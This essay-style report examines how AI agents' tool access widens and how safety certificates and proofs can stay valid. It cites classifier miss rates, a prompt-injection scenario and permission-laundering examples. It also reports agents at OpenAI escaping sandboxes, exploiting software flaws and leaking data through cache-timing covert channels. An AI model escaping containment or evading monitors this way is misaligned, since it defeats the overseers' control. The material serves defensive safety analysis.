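The same model then sorted the tools by what they do. Perception tools read data, reasoning tools analyse it, and action tools change something outside the agent, such as a file or an account balance. Fourteen people with postgraduate degrees in machine learning labelled 100 tools each and agreed with the model 81% of the time. The model also labelled each server as narrow or general-purpose. Six experts agreed with only 72% of those labels, so the figures for general-purpose tools are less reliable.

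To estimate which tools people use, Stein matched 3,854 of the servers to download counts from NPM and PyPI, the main public registries for JavaScript and Python software.

| Measure | November 2024 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Action tools, share of downloads | 27% | 65% |
| Action tools, share of downloads from commercial publishers | 21% | 71% |
| General-purpose tools, share of downloads | 41% | 50% |
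| General-purpose servers, share of servers published | about 21% | about 21% |

Most of the growth in action tools came from tools that control a browser or a whole computer, such as Microsoft's server for automating web browsing. Servers that gave the agent some way to act accounted for 94% of downloads of general-purpose servers.

Developers kept publishing about four narrow servers for every general-purpose one, so the shift came from what users chose to install. That fits the claim that customers prefer breadth. But general-purpose servers would be a minority of those published whatever customers wanted, because one browser tool works on every website, while each service needs its own narrow tool. Narrow tools lost share, but total downloads rose from about 80,000 a month in January 2025 to 14 million in February 2026, and roughly 7 million of those were still for narrow tools.

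Stein counts each download of a server as one use of every tool on it, whether or not an agent ever calls that tool. If a shop installs a payments server with one tool for reading balances and nine for moving money, the download adds one to the count of perception tools and nine to the count of action tools, even if the shop's agent only ever reads balances. This flaw matters less for confinement than it seems to, because an interface includes everything an agent could do.

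Repeated installations are a bigger problem, because a programmer who installs a browser tool on a new virtual machine every morning adds more to the download counts than a bank that installed a server once and uses it all year. The counts also leave out servers that run remotely and the ready-made connectors in chatbots. Servers for software development and other IT work account for 90% of the downloads, so the figures are a much better measure of programmers trying out tools than of shops answering customers.

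A change in the overall mix also does not show that any particular product widened. If millions of new users install browser tools while every existing refund agent keeps its original three tools, the general-purpose share still rises. Stein recorded each server's tools only once, in October 2025 or February 2026, so a server that started with read-only tools and later added a writing tool would count as able to write from its first day. If many servers changed like this, the true share of action tools in 2024 was probably below 27%, and the rise was steeper than the table shows.

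Some of the new tools can do serious damage, including payment tools, and the number of public servers offering these rose from 47 in January 2025 to 1,578 in February 2026. Medical tools, by contrast, process images but don't authorise prescriptions, although Stein warns that private systems may allow more. In a survey that Stein cites, 68% of people deploying agents typically let them take no more than ten steps before a person intervened. This is roughly what one would expect if buyers who would bear a large loss choose narrow agents.

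Adding a tool is also getting easier. The share of newly published servers with signs of an AI agent's help in writing them in their first month rose from 6% in January 2025 to 62% in February 2026. If a coding agent can write the shop's parcel tracker in ten minutes, the shop will want more such tools, but someone still has to check each one against the certificate.

### Additions to one product

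Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026), which list changes to its assistant, Claude, show the kind of step that Stein's data can't. In January 2026, Anthropic began offering Cowork, an agent for office work that runs in an isolated virtual machine and can reach files on the user's computer. In March, subscribers could let Claude open files, and point and click on their screens. In September, Anthropic began making everything Cowork does available from any conversation. In November, customers in the United States could link their bank, credit card and investment accounts so Claude could answer questions about their money.

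The closest match to the refund agent's problem came in July, when Anthropic's connector for Microsoft 365 gained tools to send email, manage calendars and create files. Until then, it could only search and read a company's email and documents. The connector kept the same name, and a company that had approved it to read documents could now have an agent that emails its customers.

However, an administrator of the company's Microsoft accounts has to consent to the new permissions, and someone also has to enable the tools for the organisation. A certificate stating that the assistant can't send email would stay true until then, and the administrators would know when it stopped being true.

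The notes show the vendor repeatedly adding access, but they also list new ways for administrators to refuse it, such as roles that control which individual tools each group of employees can use. No entry from January to mid-November 2026 takes a tool away from customers in general. Release notes exist to announce new features, though, so a quiet removal might not appear in them.

### Permissions that users give away

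Users widen interfaces too. They approve 97% of Claude Code's permission requests, though this doesn't prove they are careless, because a perfect reviewer would approve the same share if 97% of the requests were harmless. Users can also turn the requests off, and Anthropic published figures in August 2026 on how often they do.

Anthropic reports that 49.5% of active command-line users had a standing shell rule. It also reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had a rule for an interpreter, such as one allowing every command that begins with "python". A Python program can delete files, contact other computers and start other programs, so Anthropic treats such a rule as essentially the same as allowing any shell command. It isn't clear whether the 5% and 43% are shares of all active users or only of those with a standing rule. Almost everyone with a rule had allowed essentially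 any command if they are shares of all users, and about half had if they are shares of those with a rule.

A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed altogether, and 62% of users had at some point used this bypass or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command.

These users widened the interface themselves, without a new tool from Anthropic or pressure from a competitor. A developer adds one line to a settings file and saves a few seconds on every later command. Half of a vendor's customers may be running a broader interface than the one it tested and still ships.

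The habit of approving everything automatically seems to grow with experience. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an earlier Anthropic study of millions of interactions. New users of Claude Code approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for beginners.

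Anthropic interprets this as users switching from approving each step to watching the agent and stepping in when something goes wrong. That may be right, but an interruption can come too late to stop an irreversible action. The study also compares users with different amounts of experience, so part of the increase may come from cautious users giving up on the product early.

Companies and developers using Anthropic's models through its programming interface had some form of human oversight on 87% of tool calls for simple tasks, such as editing a line of code, but on only 67% for complex tasks, such as writing a compiler.

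An employer can stop its staff from widening an agent's interface, but only with a policy that it manages centrally. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) describes an instruction in a project file as only a preference, a permission rule as a control, and a sandbox as a boundary that the operating system enforces. Users can unset all three, so a certificate for an agent that many employees use would have to rest on a centrally managed policy.

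### A classifier in place of a boundary

Anthropic responded to the skipped prompts with auto mode, in which a second language model approves or blocks actions in place of a person. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) introduced it as a preview in March, when Anthropic still recommended using it in isolated environments. On 14 August, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on individual and team plans.

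Anthropic already had a sandbox that enforces real limits, but it wasn't enough for many users. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes sandboxing as safe but "high-maintenance", because someone has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the host computer breaks the isolation. Customers who want a growing set of tools find a fixed boundary tiresome, as the critics of confinement predict.

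In auto mode, the agent can read files and edit those inside the project without a check. Most other actions, including shell commands and calls to outside tools, go to the second model, called a classifier, before they run. The classifier sees the user's messages and the exact command, but not the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to approve the action, or text returned by tools, which might contain an attacker's instructions. If it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, a person again has to decide which actions run.

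The classifier's quick first pass flags anything suspicious, and a slower second pass reconsiders what was flagged. In Anthropic's tests, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and adding the second pass reduced this to 0.4%. Anthropic chose the two-pass version, which interrupts less but let through 17% of real overreaching actions, up from 6.6% with the first pass alone.

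People may be much worse than auto mode at blocking dangerous commands. Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers, who were told they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each coding session, the text of one permission request was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it, while auto mode blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but about 5% of those that appeared after they had seen at least fifty requests.

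The testers weren't working on their own projects, so people guarding their company's database would probably refuse more than 13.6%. But the decline over the session supports the idea that constant requests wear people out.

How often the classifier fails depends on what it faces. The first two rows below describe an earlier version.

| What the classifier faced | Cases | Let through |
|---|---|---|
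| Overreaching actions from real sessions at Anthropic | 52 | 17% |
| Generated attempts to send data outside | 1,000 | 5.7% |
| Dangerous commands from the study of paid testers | 1,053 | 11% |
| Attacks by the safety company Apollo Research, after Anthropic strengthened the classifier | not given | 7% |
| Prompt injections tested by the company Trajectory Labs | 720 | none |

With only 52 real cases, the miss rate for similar actions could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The classifier contributed little to the absence of successful prompt injections, because the same attacks succeeded only 0.09% of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models without it.

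The shop's refund test blocks every payment above the ceiling, however often the agent tries. A classifier that misses some dangerous actions can't replace that guarantee. If an agent makes three dangerous attempts, and each has an independent 11% chance of getting through, there is about a 30% chance (1 − 0.89³) that at least one succeeds before auto mode turns to a person.

An auditor could certify that the classifier blocked 89% of a particular set of commands on a particular date. That certificate would be useful, but it would again depend on a language model, and Anthropic would need a new test whenever it changed that model.

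Whether auto mode widens or narrows an interface depends on how the user worked before. While it is on, Claude Code suspends rules broad enough to let an agent run any program, such as those for Python, so that the classifier checks the commands they would have allowed. The rules return when the user switches to another mode. Auto mode therefore adds a check for users who had given the agent unrestricted shell access, but Anthropic concedes that it is "arguably a regression" for those who carefully read every command.

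Anthropic has an interest in these findings. Its agents are more useful when they can run for hours unattended, and it advertises that auto mode's users produce 25% more output. It ran the tests itself or with outside firms, and it published the results alongside figures in which a competitor's product did worse. It also stopped charging most users for the classifier's computation, which removes one reason to turn the classifier off.

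Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about prompt injection, agreed in August that a classifier is better than endless requests for approval, but wanted more independent confirmation of the results. He described an attack he doubted any version of auto mode could stop. The instructions for third-party software tell the agent to fetch files with a helper program before running the tests, and the helper program sends the user's data to an attacker. The command looks like an ordinary part of the job. Willison concluded that he would rather find a productive way to run agents without access to data or tools that could cause harm, so his distrust of the alternative makes him a potential customer for a narrow agent.

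In October 2026, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on its individual and team plans. It noted that the data it had published applied only to Claude Code. A classifier's miss rate on shell commands is weak evidence of how often it would wrongly approve an email containing a customer's address. The apps had gained the Microsoft 365 writing tools three months earlier. Replacing a person's approval with a classifier's may be reasonable for an assistant that only reads documents, and letting an assistant send email may be reasonable if a person approves each message, but neither assessment covers an assistant that sends email with only a classifier's approval.

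### Other vendors and platforms

Other vendors have made similar changes. OpenAI's programming agent, Codex, and Cursor's agent both have an automatic review mode. Cursor reports that about 7% of chats in this mode lead to an interruption, whereas some large customers previously saw roughly 40% of actions blocked. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because one counts chats and the other counts actions, but Cursor presents fewer interruptions as an improvement. Competition may have pushed the three companies in the same direction, or they may have found the same answer to users' complaints.

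Users can't always narrow an agent's access. *How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. Users couldn't revoke Claude Cowork's permission to read or delete files in a folder once they had granted it. ChatGPT's agent mode offered no way to set permissions for its remote browser. In Codex, automatic review applied to every tool in a session, so a user couldn't approve payments personally and leave the rest to automatic review. But automated checks sometimes reduced what an agent could do. ChatGPT once refused an action even though the request described the email involved as safe.

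At least one platform still requires approval for some agent actions. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a system in which agents help scientists run computing workflows. By default, an agent may edit files in the user's workflow and data directories, but it must ask before submitting a workflow or writing anywhere else in the user's home directory. Its developers added the rule about other directories after trying the system, because an agent that could edit its own configuration might change its own permissions. They haven't moved any class of action to full autonomy. This is weak evidence about commercial products, since a research platform may face less competitive pressure than Anthropic or Cursor does. But it shows that experience with agents can lead developers to tighten a boundary.

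### The pauses at OpenAI and Anthropic

In 2026, agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were training or testing gained unauthorised access to outside computer systems several times. These cases are a good test of whether incidents cause companies to narrow interfaces, because they received wide publicity and both companies had the expertise to respond.

OpenAI narrowed its agents' interfaces after an incident in July. According to its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it stopped running its most advanced models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It soon restored a more limited way to run code, then decided case by case which work could resume. For two weeks it also paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it planned to release, and it held back its largest planned training run for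 longer.

OpenAI reported that these measures caused serious costs and delays to its research, and estimated that its new monitoring requires extra computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use.

In September, a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access, and OpenAI again paused the training of its most capable models. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Resumes Advanced AI Training Following Security Strengthenings* reports that this pause lasted 11 days. During the pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own sandboxes. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and reached the live internet. The Hans India's *OpenAI resumes AI training without live internet* describes how some also passed information between isolated environments by measuring small differences in the timing of a processor's memory cache. This channel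 used no file or network connection, so a list of the agents' tools would have given no hint of it. Lampson had warned about such hidden channels in 1973.

OpenAI resumed training on 1 October with its models barred from the internet. The models now practise searching and browsing on a stored copy of web pages. This narrows the interface substantially, because OpenAI replaced a general-purpose tool with a bounded one. How well the new boundary holds is less certain. Earlier in the year, two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, reviewed OpenAI's internal systems and found weaknesses, including one that could have hidden hundreds of an agent's actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the two organisations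 hadn't verified the fixes.

Anthropic had started restricting its own work before the summer's incidents. In April, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the company froze changes to the environments it uses to train models by reinforcement learning for about a month. Staff flagged problems in more than 10% of the environments and had to re-certify each repaired one before using it again. About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy work, and product teams stopped developing most new features until they had met set criteria, which most teams had done by early summer.

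After the incidents, Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models and briefly paused its own cybersecurity tests. It also paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. By the end of August, the tests were running again and most training had resumed, but some high-risk environments were still paused pending a manual review or a better classifier.

### Limits on training, and the products on sale

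Nearly all of these limits apply to training and testing. Anthropic now asks outside testers to use a sealed sandbox with no internet access by default and to check it before every evaluation. It says these practices don't apply to customers who use models with safeguards, such as Claude Fable 5.

The difference makes sense because security testers often work with models that have reduced safeguards. They also run the same test thousands of times, which favours persistence and unusual ways around an obstacle. OpenAI likewise said that incidents in outside tests of its models occurred in configurations that didn't reflect ordinary use.

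The spring pause on new features affected products and may have slowed the widening of their interfaces. The only new features in Anthropic's release notes for May are controls and compliance tools for administrators. But in late June employees could delegate work to Claude from the messaging service Slack, and the Microsoft 365 writing tools followed two weeks later. The company's products kept widening after the summer's incidents. Anthropic disclosed three incidents on 30 July and announced auto mode as the default on 7 August. It extended auto mode to most Claude apps in October and added the link to bank accounts in November.

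We would expect this pattern if firms restrict access when they bear much of the loss themselves. When an agent escapes during training, the developer has to investigate, and its own systems and reputation are at risk. Removing internet access from a training environment also takes no feature away from customers. In a product, the customer may bear more of the loss and will notice missing access immediately. But the stronger safeguards in released models could also explain the pattern, and neither company has published enough about its decisions to show which reason mattered more.

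Restrictions can also loosen once the immediate danger has passed. IT Brief New Zealand reports that OpenAI resumed limited internal use of a model it had paused under deliberately cautious controls, and later adjusted those controls to cause fewer unnecessary interruptions. Such adjustments may remove only false alarms, but someone has to measure what else they let through. In Anthropic's classifier, the pass that removed most false alarms also more than doubled the share of overreaching actions that the classifier missed.

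## Whether a proof survives an added tool

Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector gained tools for sending email in July 2026, after which a proof about the read-only version would no longer have described the product. Updating such a proof can take one extra line or a new argument, depending on what the new tool adds. The refund agent is a small enough example to show the difference.

### What has to be proved again

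The proof of the refund ceiling uses a set *C* of acceptable states and shows that no action leads out of it. It has a separate part, P(a), for each action *a*:

P(a): f(x, a, w) ∈ C   for every x ∈ C and every w ∈ W.

The proof consists of P(a) for every action *a* in the set *A*. If the shop adds a set *B* of new actions, it needs P(a) for every action in *A* ∪ *B*. It has already proved P(a) for the actions in *A*, so it only has to prove P(b) for each new action *b*.

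The shop doesn't have to examine combinations of old and new tools. P(b) covers every state in *C*, including any that the old tools produced, and guarantees that the next state is also in *C*, so the old parts of the proof still apply there. Adding a fourth tool raises the number of possible five-call sequences from 243 to 1,024 but adds only one case to the proof.

Suppose the shop lets the agent refund to gift cards as well as bank cards. If the new tool applies the existing test to the same running total *r* of refunds on the order, the new case in the proof takes one line.

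But the programmer might instead give gift cards their own running total. The new tool then never changes *r*, so P(b) holds trivially and the proof still holds. A customer can now get £50 on a bank card and another £50 on a gift card for the same order, because the gift-card total is new state that the old set *C* does not limit.

Checking only the new actions is enough if the set *C* is unchanged, the old tools still do what they did, nothing new can happen from outside, and the state records everything the property depends on.

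### Raising the refund limit

Suppose a manager raises only the limit in the refund test, from £50 to £500. The agent can then refund £60 on an order with no earlier refunds, which leads out of *C*. The check fails for the new amounts, and the shop can no longer truthfully certify a £50 ceiling.

To certify a £500 ceiling instead, the shop needs a larger set, containing every state in which *r* ≤ 500 for each order. The old proof checked the tools only from states with at most £50 refunded on each order, so the shop has to check all three tools, not just the new refund amounts, from the states the larger set adds. This is easy here, because reading an order and drafting a reply never change the total, and the argument for the refund tool works with 500 in place of 50.

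The shop could even prove the ceiling once for any limit *L*, since a tool that pays an amount *m* only when *m* ≥ 0 and *r* + *m* ≤ *L* keeps *r* at or below *L*. If the manager then raised the limit, the shop would only have to change the figure on the certificate. The proof would still hold, but the most the agent could pay out over ten thousand orders would rise from £500,000 to £5 million.

Lowering the limit can also leave some orders outside the proof. Suppose the shop lowers the limit back to £50 after a month, when some orders already have £300 refunded. Forward invariance protects only a system that starts inside the set, and this one starts outside it. The tool will block further refunds on those orders, but the shop can certify the £50 limit only for orders that are still within it.

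The higher limit also affects the data property, because the agent can encode information in a refund amount. Re-proving only the ceiling would therefore not be enough. The number of possible amounts rises from 5,001 to 50,001, which increases the information one refund can carry from a little over 12 bits to about 15.6, enough for four digits of a telephone number instead of three.

### Adding an email tool

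Suppose an agent gains an email tool that lets it write to any address and read the replies. The model used in the proof then has to change. Its state must include what the agent has sent and to whom. Strangers can send the agent text, and the people who receive its emails may act on them. The old proof is about *f*, but the new system has a different function, *f*′.

Parts of the old proof may still be usable, but the shop needs an argument for reusing them. The refund ceiling still holds if the old tools handle refunds as before, whatever is in the mailbox, and if no email can lead to a payment above the ceiling. The second condition can fail even though the email tool has no access to the refund records. Suppose the accounts department makes manual refunds when a colleague emails to ask for one. The agent can write "please refund £300 on order 1187", and a person will pay it. The customer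 can then receive more than the ceiling, although every refund made through the refund tool stays within it. To rule this out, the shop has to include the accounts department in its model, for instance by putting manual refunds through the same test, or stop the agent from writing to that department.

Text returned by an added tool is less of a problem for the proven limit on what the agent can do, because the proof already covers any request the model might be tricked into making. The text matters if ordinary software or an employee acts on it, or if the proven property depends on what the model writes.

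The data property depends on what the model writes. Under the original certificate, only payment details could leave the firm, so the first email containing a customer's name would violate it. The shop needs a new requirement, perhaps that details of an order go only to the email address on that order. The shop can prove this if the agent only chooses an order and one of a few fixed templates, and ordinary code fills in the address and text, but not if the agent writes freely.

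Even with templates, the proof now depends on facts that didn't matter before. If the shop's website lets anyone with an order number change the email address on that order, an attacker can redirect the next message. The old model could leave that page out because the agent never sent anything to the address.

The shop's other possible changes vary in how much of each proof they leave standing.

| Change | Refund ceiling | Data property |
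|---|---|---|
| The agent gains a parcel tracker | One new case, which is trivial if the tracker can't alter refunds | Fails, because each lookup sends a postcode to the courier |
| The order tool opens any customer's order | New cases, all trivial | Any leak can now reach every customer's data |
| The supplier replaces the code behind the order tool | The old case for this tool no longer applies | Fails if the new code copies lookups to the supplier |
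| Nobody reads the agent's replies before they go out | Holds unless a reply can trigger a payment | The old proof no longer applies, because it relied on the employee |

The supplier's new code and the missing employee add no actions, so someone comparing the old and new lists of tools would find nothing to check.

### A new model or a new tool

An influential objection to proofs about AI agents is that developers would have to redo them constantly. Jilk (2016) makes this argument about proofs of an agent's own code in *Limits to Verification and Validation of Agentic Behavior*. He describes an agent as a rule that picks the next action based on its history, meaning everything it has received and done, and supposes somebody has specified which histories are acceptable. No algorithm can then decide, for every possible agent, whether its history will always be acceptable.

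A proof about one particular agent may still be possible. Jilk points out that an agent that never does anything is easy to verify. But a proof by hand covers only one version of the code, so someone has to repeat it after every modification. If the agent learns, the proof also has to account for everything the agent might have learned from. Engineers do verify microprocessors, but Jilk notes that a microprocessor's specification is generally stable once detailed design begins, whereas he expected the specification of a general AI system to keep changing.

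His alternative, which he calls a "deontological governor", is a separate program that receives the agent's inputs and proposed action, and passes on the action only if the rules permit it. Once verified, the governor doesn't need to change when the agent's code does, but any change to the agent's inputs or outputs requires an update to the governor's rules.

The shop's refund test is a small governor of this kind, and Jilk's distinction agrees with the derivation above: replacing the language model requires no new proof of the ceiling, but adding a tool requires at least a new case. His argument that proofs must be repeated at every revision is therefore a strong objection to verifying the agent itself, but a much weaker one to verifying a boundary around it. It still applies to the boundary whenever a vendor adds tools, which vendors often do.

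Jilk also warns that a governor checks actions, while people care about consequences, which no one can fully predict from a list of permitted outputs. He concludes that people should stop speaking of certainty about general AI. But he says the same methods may be useful for narrow systems, and a refund agent is a narrow system.

*Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) proposes an audit that records an agent's performance in simulated situations in a signed "Trust Certificate". The signature covers a hash of the code (a short fingerprint that changes if the code does), the model version, and the version of the formal description of the business and its regulations. A change to any of these voids the certificate, and the audit must start again.

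This is sensible for an audit, since a new model may behave differently in the same situations. For the refund ceiling, though, the rule would void the certificate needlessly whenever the language model changed. It would also be too loose, because the certificate would stay valid when the supplier changed the order tool's code, unless the hash also covered software on the supplier's machines. Tuan and Sanyal present the rule as a design requirement and did not test it in their pilot study.

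### Safe apart and unsafe together

The invariance proof allows the shop to check a new tool in isolation. Many safety reviews do the same without such a proof, which can lead to serious errors. Spera (2026), in *Safety is Non-Compositional*, proves that two agents can each be unable to reach a forbidden capability alone and still reach it together.

Spera represents a system as a set of capabilities and a list of rules. Under each rule, an agent that has all the capabilities in a set *S* also gets those in a set *T*. The closure of a set *A*, written cl(A), contains everything an agent can eventually reach by starting with *A* and applying the rules. The set *A* is safe if cl(A) contains nothing forbidden.

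The proof needs only three capabilities, u₁, u₂ and *f*, of which *f* is forbidden. The only rule is that u₁ and u₂ together give *f*. Then

cl({u₁}) = {u₁},   cl({u₂}) = {u₂},   cl({u₁, u₂}) = {u₁, u₂, f}.

Each agent is safe alone, but combining them is unsafe. In the earlier example, where a manager approved two changes separately, u₁ stands for opening any customer's order, u₂ for sending a reply that nobody has read, and *f* for giving a stranger someone else's address.

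Analysts often model such systems with a graph in which an arrow from *u* to *v* means that capability *u* alone is enough to get *v*. This graph can't show that *f* requires both u₁ and u₂. If the analyst draws an arrow from u₁ to *f*, an agent that has only u₁ will wrongly appear able to get *f*. If she leaves the arrows out, an agent that has both will wrongly appear unable to get it. She could add a point for "u₁ and u₂ together", but only if she already knew that the combination mattered.

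Testing every pair of tools would catch this example but miss a forbidden capability that requires three tools. Thirty tools form 4,060 groups of three, and a forbidden capability may require more than three.

Spera describes the counterexample as "intentionally minimal" and doesn't claim that its mathematics is new. Computer scientists had long known of similar failures in logic and in models of concurrent systems, and security researchers have for decades studied attacks that combine permissions. The paper's contribution is a version of the problem that applies to agents and their tools.

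The same framework also makes the problem easy to check if somebody has written down the rules. For each rule, a program counts how many required capabilities are still missing. Whenever the agent gains a capability, the program reduces the count for each rule that requires it, and when a count reaches zero, the agent gains whatever that rule provides. In the example, u₁ reduces the count from two to one and u₂ reduces it to zero, so the program finds *f*. The running time grows only in proportion to the size of the rule list. After a change, the shop can run the program once on the whole set of tools instead of trying each combination.

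Knowing the rules is the difficult part. Spera examined 900 multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks and found that 42.6% included a step that needed several capabilities at once. This suggests that joint requirements are common, but it doesn't measure how many are dangerous. An automated rule identified many of the joint requirements, and a tenth of the sample was checked by hand. Replications on two other benchmarks were unfinished. Spera works for the company Minerva CQ and discloses a provisional patent on the method.

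Another of the paper's theorems is that adding a capability gives an agent with many capabilities no more new ones than it gives an agent with few. The paper's own three-capability example contradicts this, because adding u₂ gives one new capability to an agent with none and two to an agent that already has u₁. The main result doesn't depend on this theorem, but the error matters when an interface is widened gradually, because a company can't assume that its tenth tool is less dangerous than its third.

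### When every call has permission

Combinations of tools can also go wrong because of the data that passes between them. Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *ChainCaps*, call this "permission laundering". In their example, someone asks an agent for an executive summary. The agent reads a salary spreadsheet, fetches industry figures from the web, summarises both and emails the result to a distribution list. It has permission for each of the four calls, but together they send out salary data that was meant to stay inside the company.

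This can happen without an attacker or a faulty tool. Jiang and colleagues also cite a project that found 365 vulnerabilities involving several tools across 19 of 20 real agent applications. In their own tests of five models without a defence, attacks of this general kind succeeded in 25% to 68% of runs. They designed the tasks to provoke such failures, so these rates don't measure how often laundering happens in ordinary office work.

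Spera's method would flag any agent that can both read salaries and send email, if the rules listed that combination as dangerous. It would therefore also rule out an agent that reads salaries for one job and emails lunch menus for another. To allow both jobs but stop salary data from being emailed, the software has to track where the contents of each email came from.

Checking each call separately fails here because the email check doesn't account for the spreadsheet, just as a refund test fails when it ignores earlier refunds. In both cases, the property depends on history that the state leaves out, so an invariance proof is possible only once the state includes that history.

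### Rules under which combinations stay safe

The derivation for the gift-card tool allowed the shop to ignore combinations without contradicting Spera's theorem, because the proofs make different assumptions. An agent with either u₁ or u₂ is safe as long as nobody supplies the other. Each agent's proof relies on a set of acceptable states, and the other agent takes the system out of that set.

Suppose the shop had used one set for both, containing only states in which the system lacks *f* and doesn't have u₁ and u₂ together. Adding u₂ to a system that already has u₁ would then take it out of the set, so the check on the new capability would fail. If every tool keeps the system inside the same set, any combination of those tools does too. The shop can therefore check tools one at a time, but it has to check them all against the same set, which must account for every way they can interact.

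Jiang and colleagues prove that a rule prevents laundering if it lets data combined from several sources go only where data from each source may go. The proof assumes that the tool descriptions are correct and that the software can detect the data's movement.

Researchers who worked on military computer systems met the same problem in the 1980s. Daryl McCullough showed that connecting two components, each secure under a standard definition, could produce a system that was not secure under that definition. He proposed a stricter definition that a combined system meets whenever its components do. In the 1990s, John McLean developed a more general theory of which security properties still hold after which kinds of connection. Their work suggests that a vendor that expects to add components should choose a property that will still hold after they are added, even if it is harder to prove for the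 first component.

*Detecting Cascade Vulnerability in Linear Time* (2000) deals with a similar weakness in computer networks, where each computer's official approval is correct for that computer but doesn't cover the network. Suppose one computer may hold top-secret and secret files, another may hold secret and confidential files, and a link carries secret files between them. An attacker who defeats the separation between levels on both computers can pass a top-secret file to someone cleared only for confidential ones. A single computer holding both top-secret and confidential files would have needed a stronger rating than either of these has.

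The paper gives an algorithm that finds such paths. If the number of data classes is fixed and the classes form a simple ranking, its running time is proportional to the number of computers and links. The best earlier method took time proportional to the cube of the number of computers. Here too, the authority can't infer the safety of the whole from approvals of the parts, but it can check the whole quickly.

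### What undecidability rules out

The most famous negative result about permissions, from Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman's *Protection in Operating Systems* (1976), is stronger than any of these. The paper models a computer's permissions as a table. Each row is a subject, such as a running program, each column is an object, such as a file, and each cell lists the subject's rights to the object. A command tests whether certain rights are present, then changes the table by adding or removing rights, or by creating or destroying subjects and objects.

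"Protection in Operating Systems" (Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman, 1976) proves that no algorithm can determine, for every system, whether some sequence of commands could put a given right into a cell of the access matrix that didn't have it before.

The proof makes the table behave like a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. A chain of subjects, each owning the next, represents the tape. The symbol at each place on the tape and the machine's current state are stored as rights that subjects have over themselves. Each command performs one move of the machine and creates a new subject when the tape runs out. A particular right appears only if the machine reaches its final state, so an algorithm that could always predict whether the right appears would solve the halting problem. The halting problem also limits the certification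 of agents with a shell.

Restricting what commands can do helps, but not always enough. If commands can't create anything, the question becomes decidable but can still take an impractically long time to answer. If each command makes only one change, an algorithm exists, but Harrison and colleagues considered such systems unrealistic. For example, a program couldn't create a file and become its owner in a single command. According to Purdue University's lecture slides *The Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Model*, the question stays undecidable even if commands can't remove anything, which roughly describes a product that only gains permissions.

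In *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, Tripunitara and Li later found two errors in the 1976 paper, one in the proof about commands that make a single change and the other in an argument that extends the question to a particular object. They repaired both, and the main result still holds.

The result has often discouraged people more than it should. Tripunitara and Li describe a small system in which only one command can give someone the right to read a file, and only someone who already has that right can use it. Nobody has the right at the start, so nobody can ever get it. This is a complete proof, and it has the same form as the proof of the refund ceiling. Harrison and colleagues made a similar point with programming languages. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary grammar is ambiguous, but designers can keep to grammars that a simple test shows to be unambiguous,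 and most programming languages have such grammars.

Safety, meaning whether a right can reach a given subject, is also decidable for some restricted classes of permission system. Jones, Lipton and Snyder (1976), in *A Linear time algorithm for deciding security*, studied what became known as the take-grant model. A subject with the "take" right over another can take any right the other has, and a subject with the "grant" right can give the other any of its own. Subjects can also create new objects without limit. Because the rules for passing on rights are fixed, an algorithm can decide safety in time proportional to the size of the system. Li and Tripunitara, in *On Safety in Discretionary Access Control*, call it a "myth" that safety is undecidable whenever owners control access to their own files. They give an algorithm for one well-known scheme of that kind, with a running time that grows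 with the cube of the input size.

The refund agent is a restricted case because it has three tools and can't create new ones, and the proof of its ceiling takes a paragraph. An agent that can connect itself to any MCP server is closer to the general model, because each server may bring its own rules. The take-grant model suggests a compromise in which the shop lets the agent connect to any number of servers under one fixed rule. For example, the rule might be that a new server can receive only data the agent could already send outside the firm.

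This theory also assumes that the people in charge can be trusted. An owner can always give a right away, so Harrison and colleagues advise removing trusted people from the table before asking whether a right can leak. For the shop, the analysis might correctly conclude that the agent can't obtain an email tool by itself, but it wouldn't cover a manager who adds one because customers keep asking for it.

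## Technical ways to keep a certificate current

Extending the proof of the refund ceiling to gift cards may take only one line, but somebody has to notice the new tool, write the line and stop the agent from using the tool until the proof covers it. Several research groups have built software that detects changes, limits what a change can do, or withdraws permissions when the evidence behind them goes out of date.

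### Tying a certificate to a configuration

The simplest method voids the certificate whenever the agent's configuration changes. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, describes a signed digital certificate that names the agent's model and contains a hash of its tools. Each tool has an entry with its identifier, its version, a hash *h* of its code and its permissions *P*. The software puts the entries in a standard order and computes

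H_cert = SHA-256({(id_i, version_i, h_i, P_i)}),

where SHA-256 is a common method of computing hashes. When the agent requests access to something protected, a verifier computes the same hash from the agent's current tools. It allows access only if the two match. After any change to the tools, the agent stays locked out until a person or organisation authorises the new configuration. Conversations and user preferences aren't part of the hash, so ordinary use doesn't void the certificate.

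This certificate is an approval, not a proof. The signature establishes that somebody accepted a particular configuration, not that the configuration is safe.

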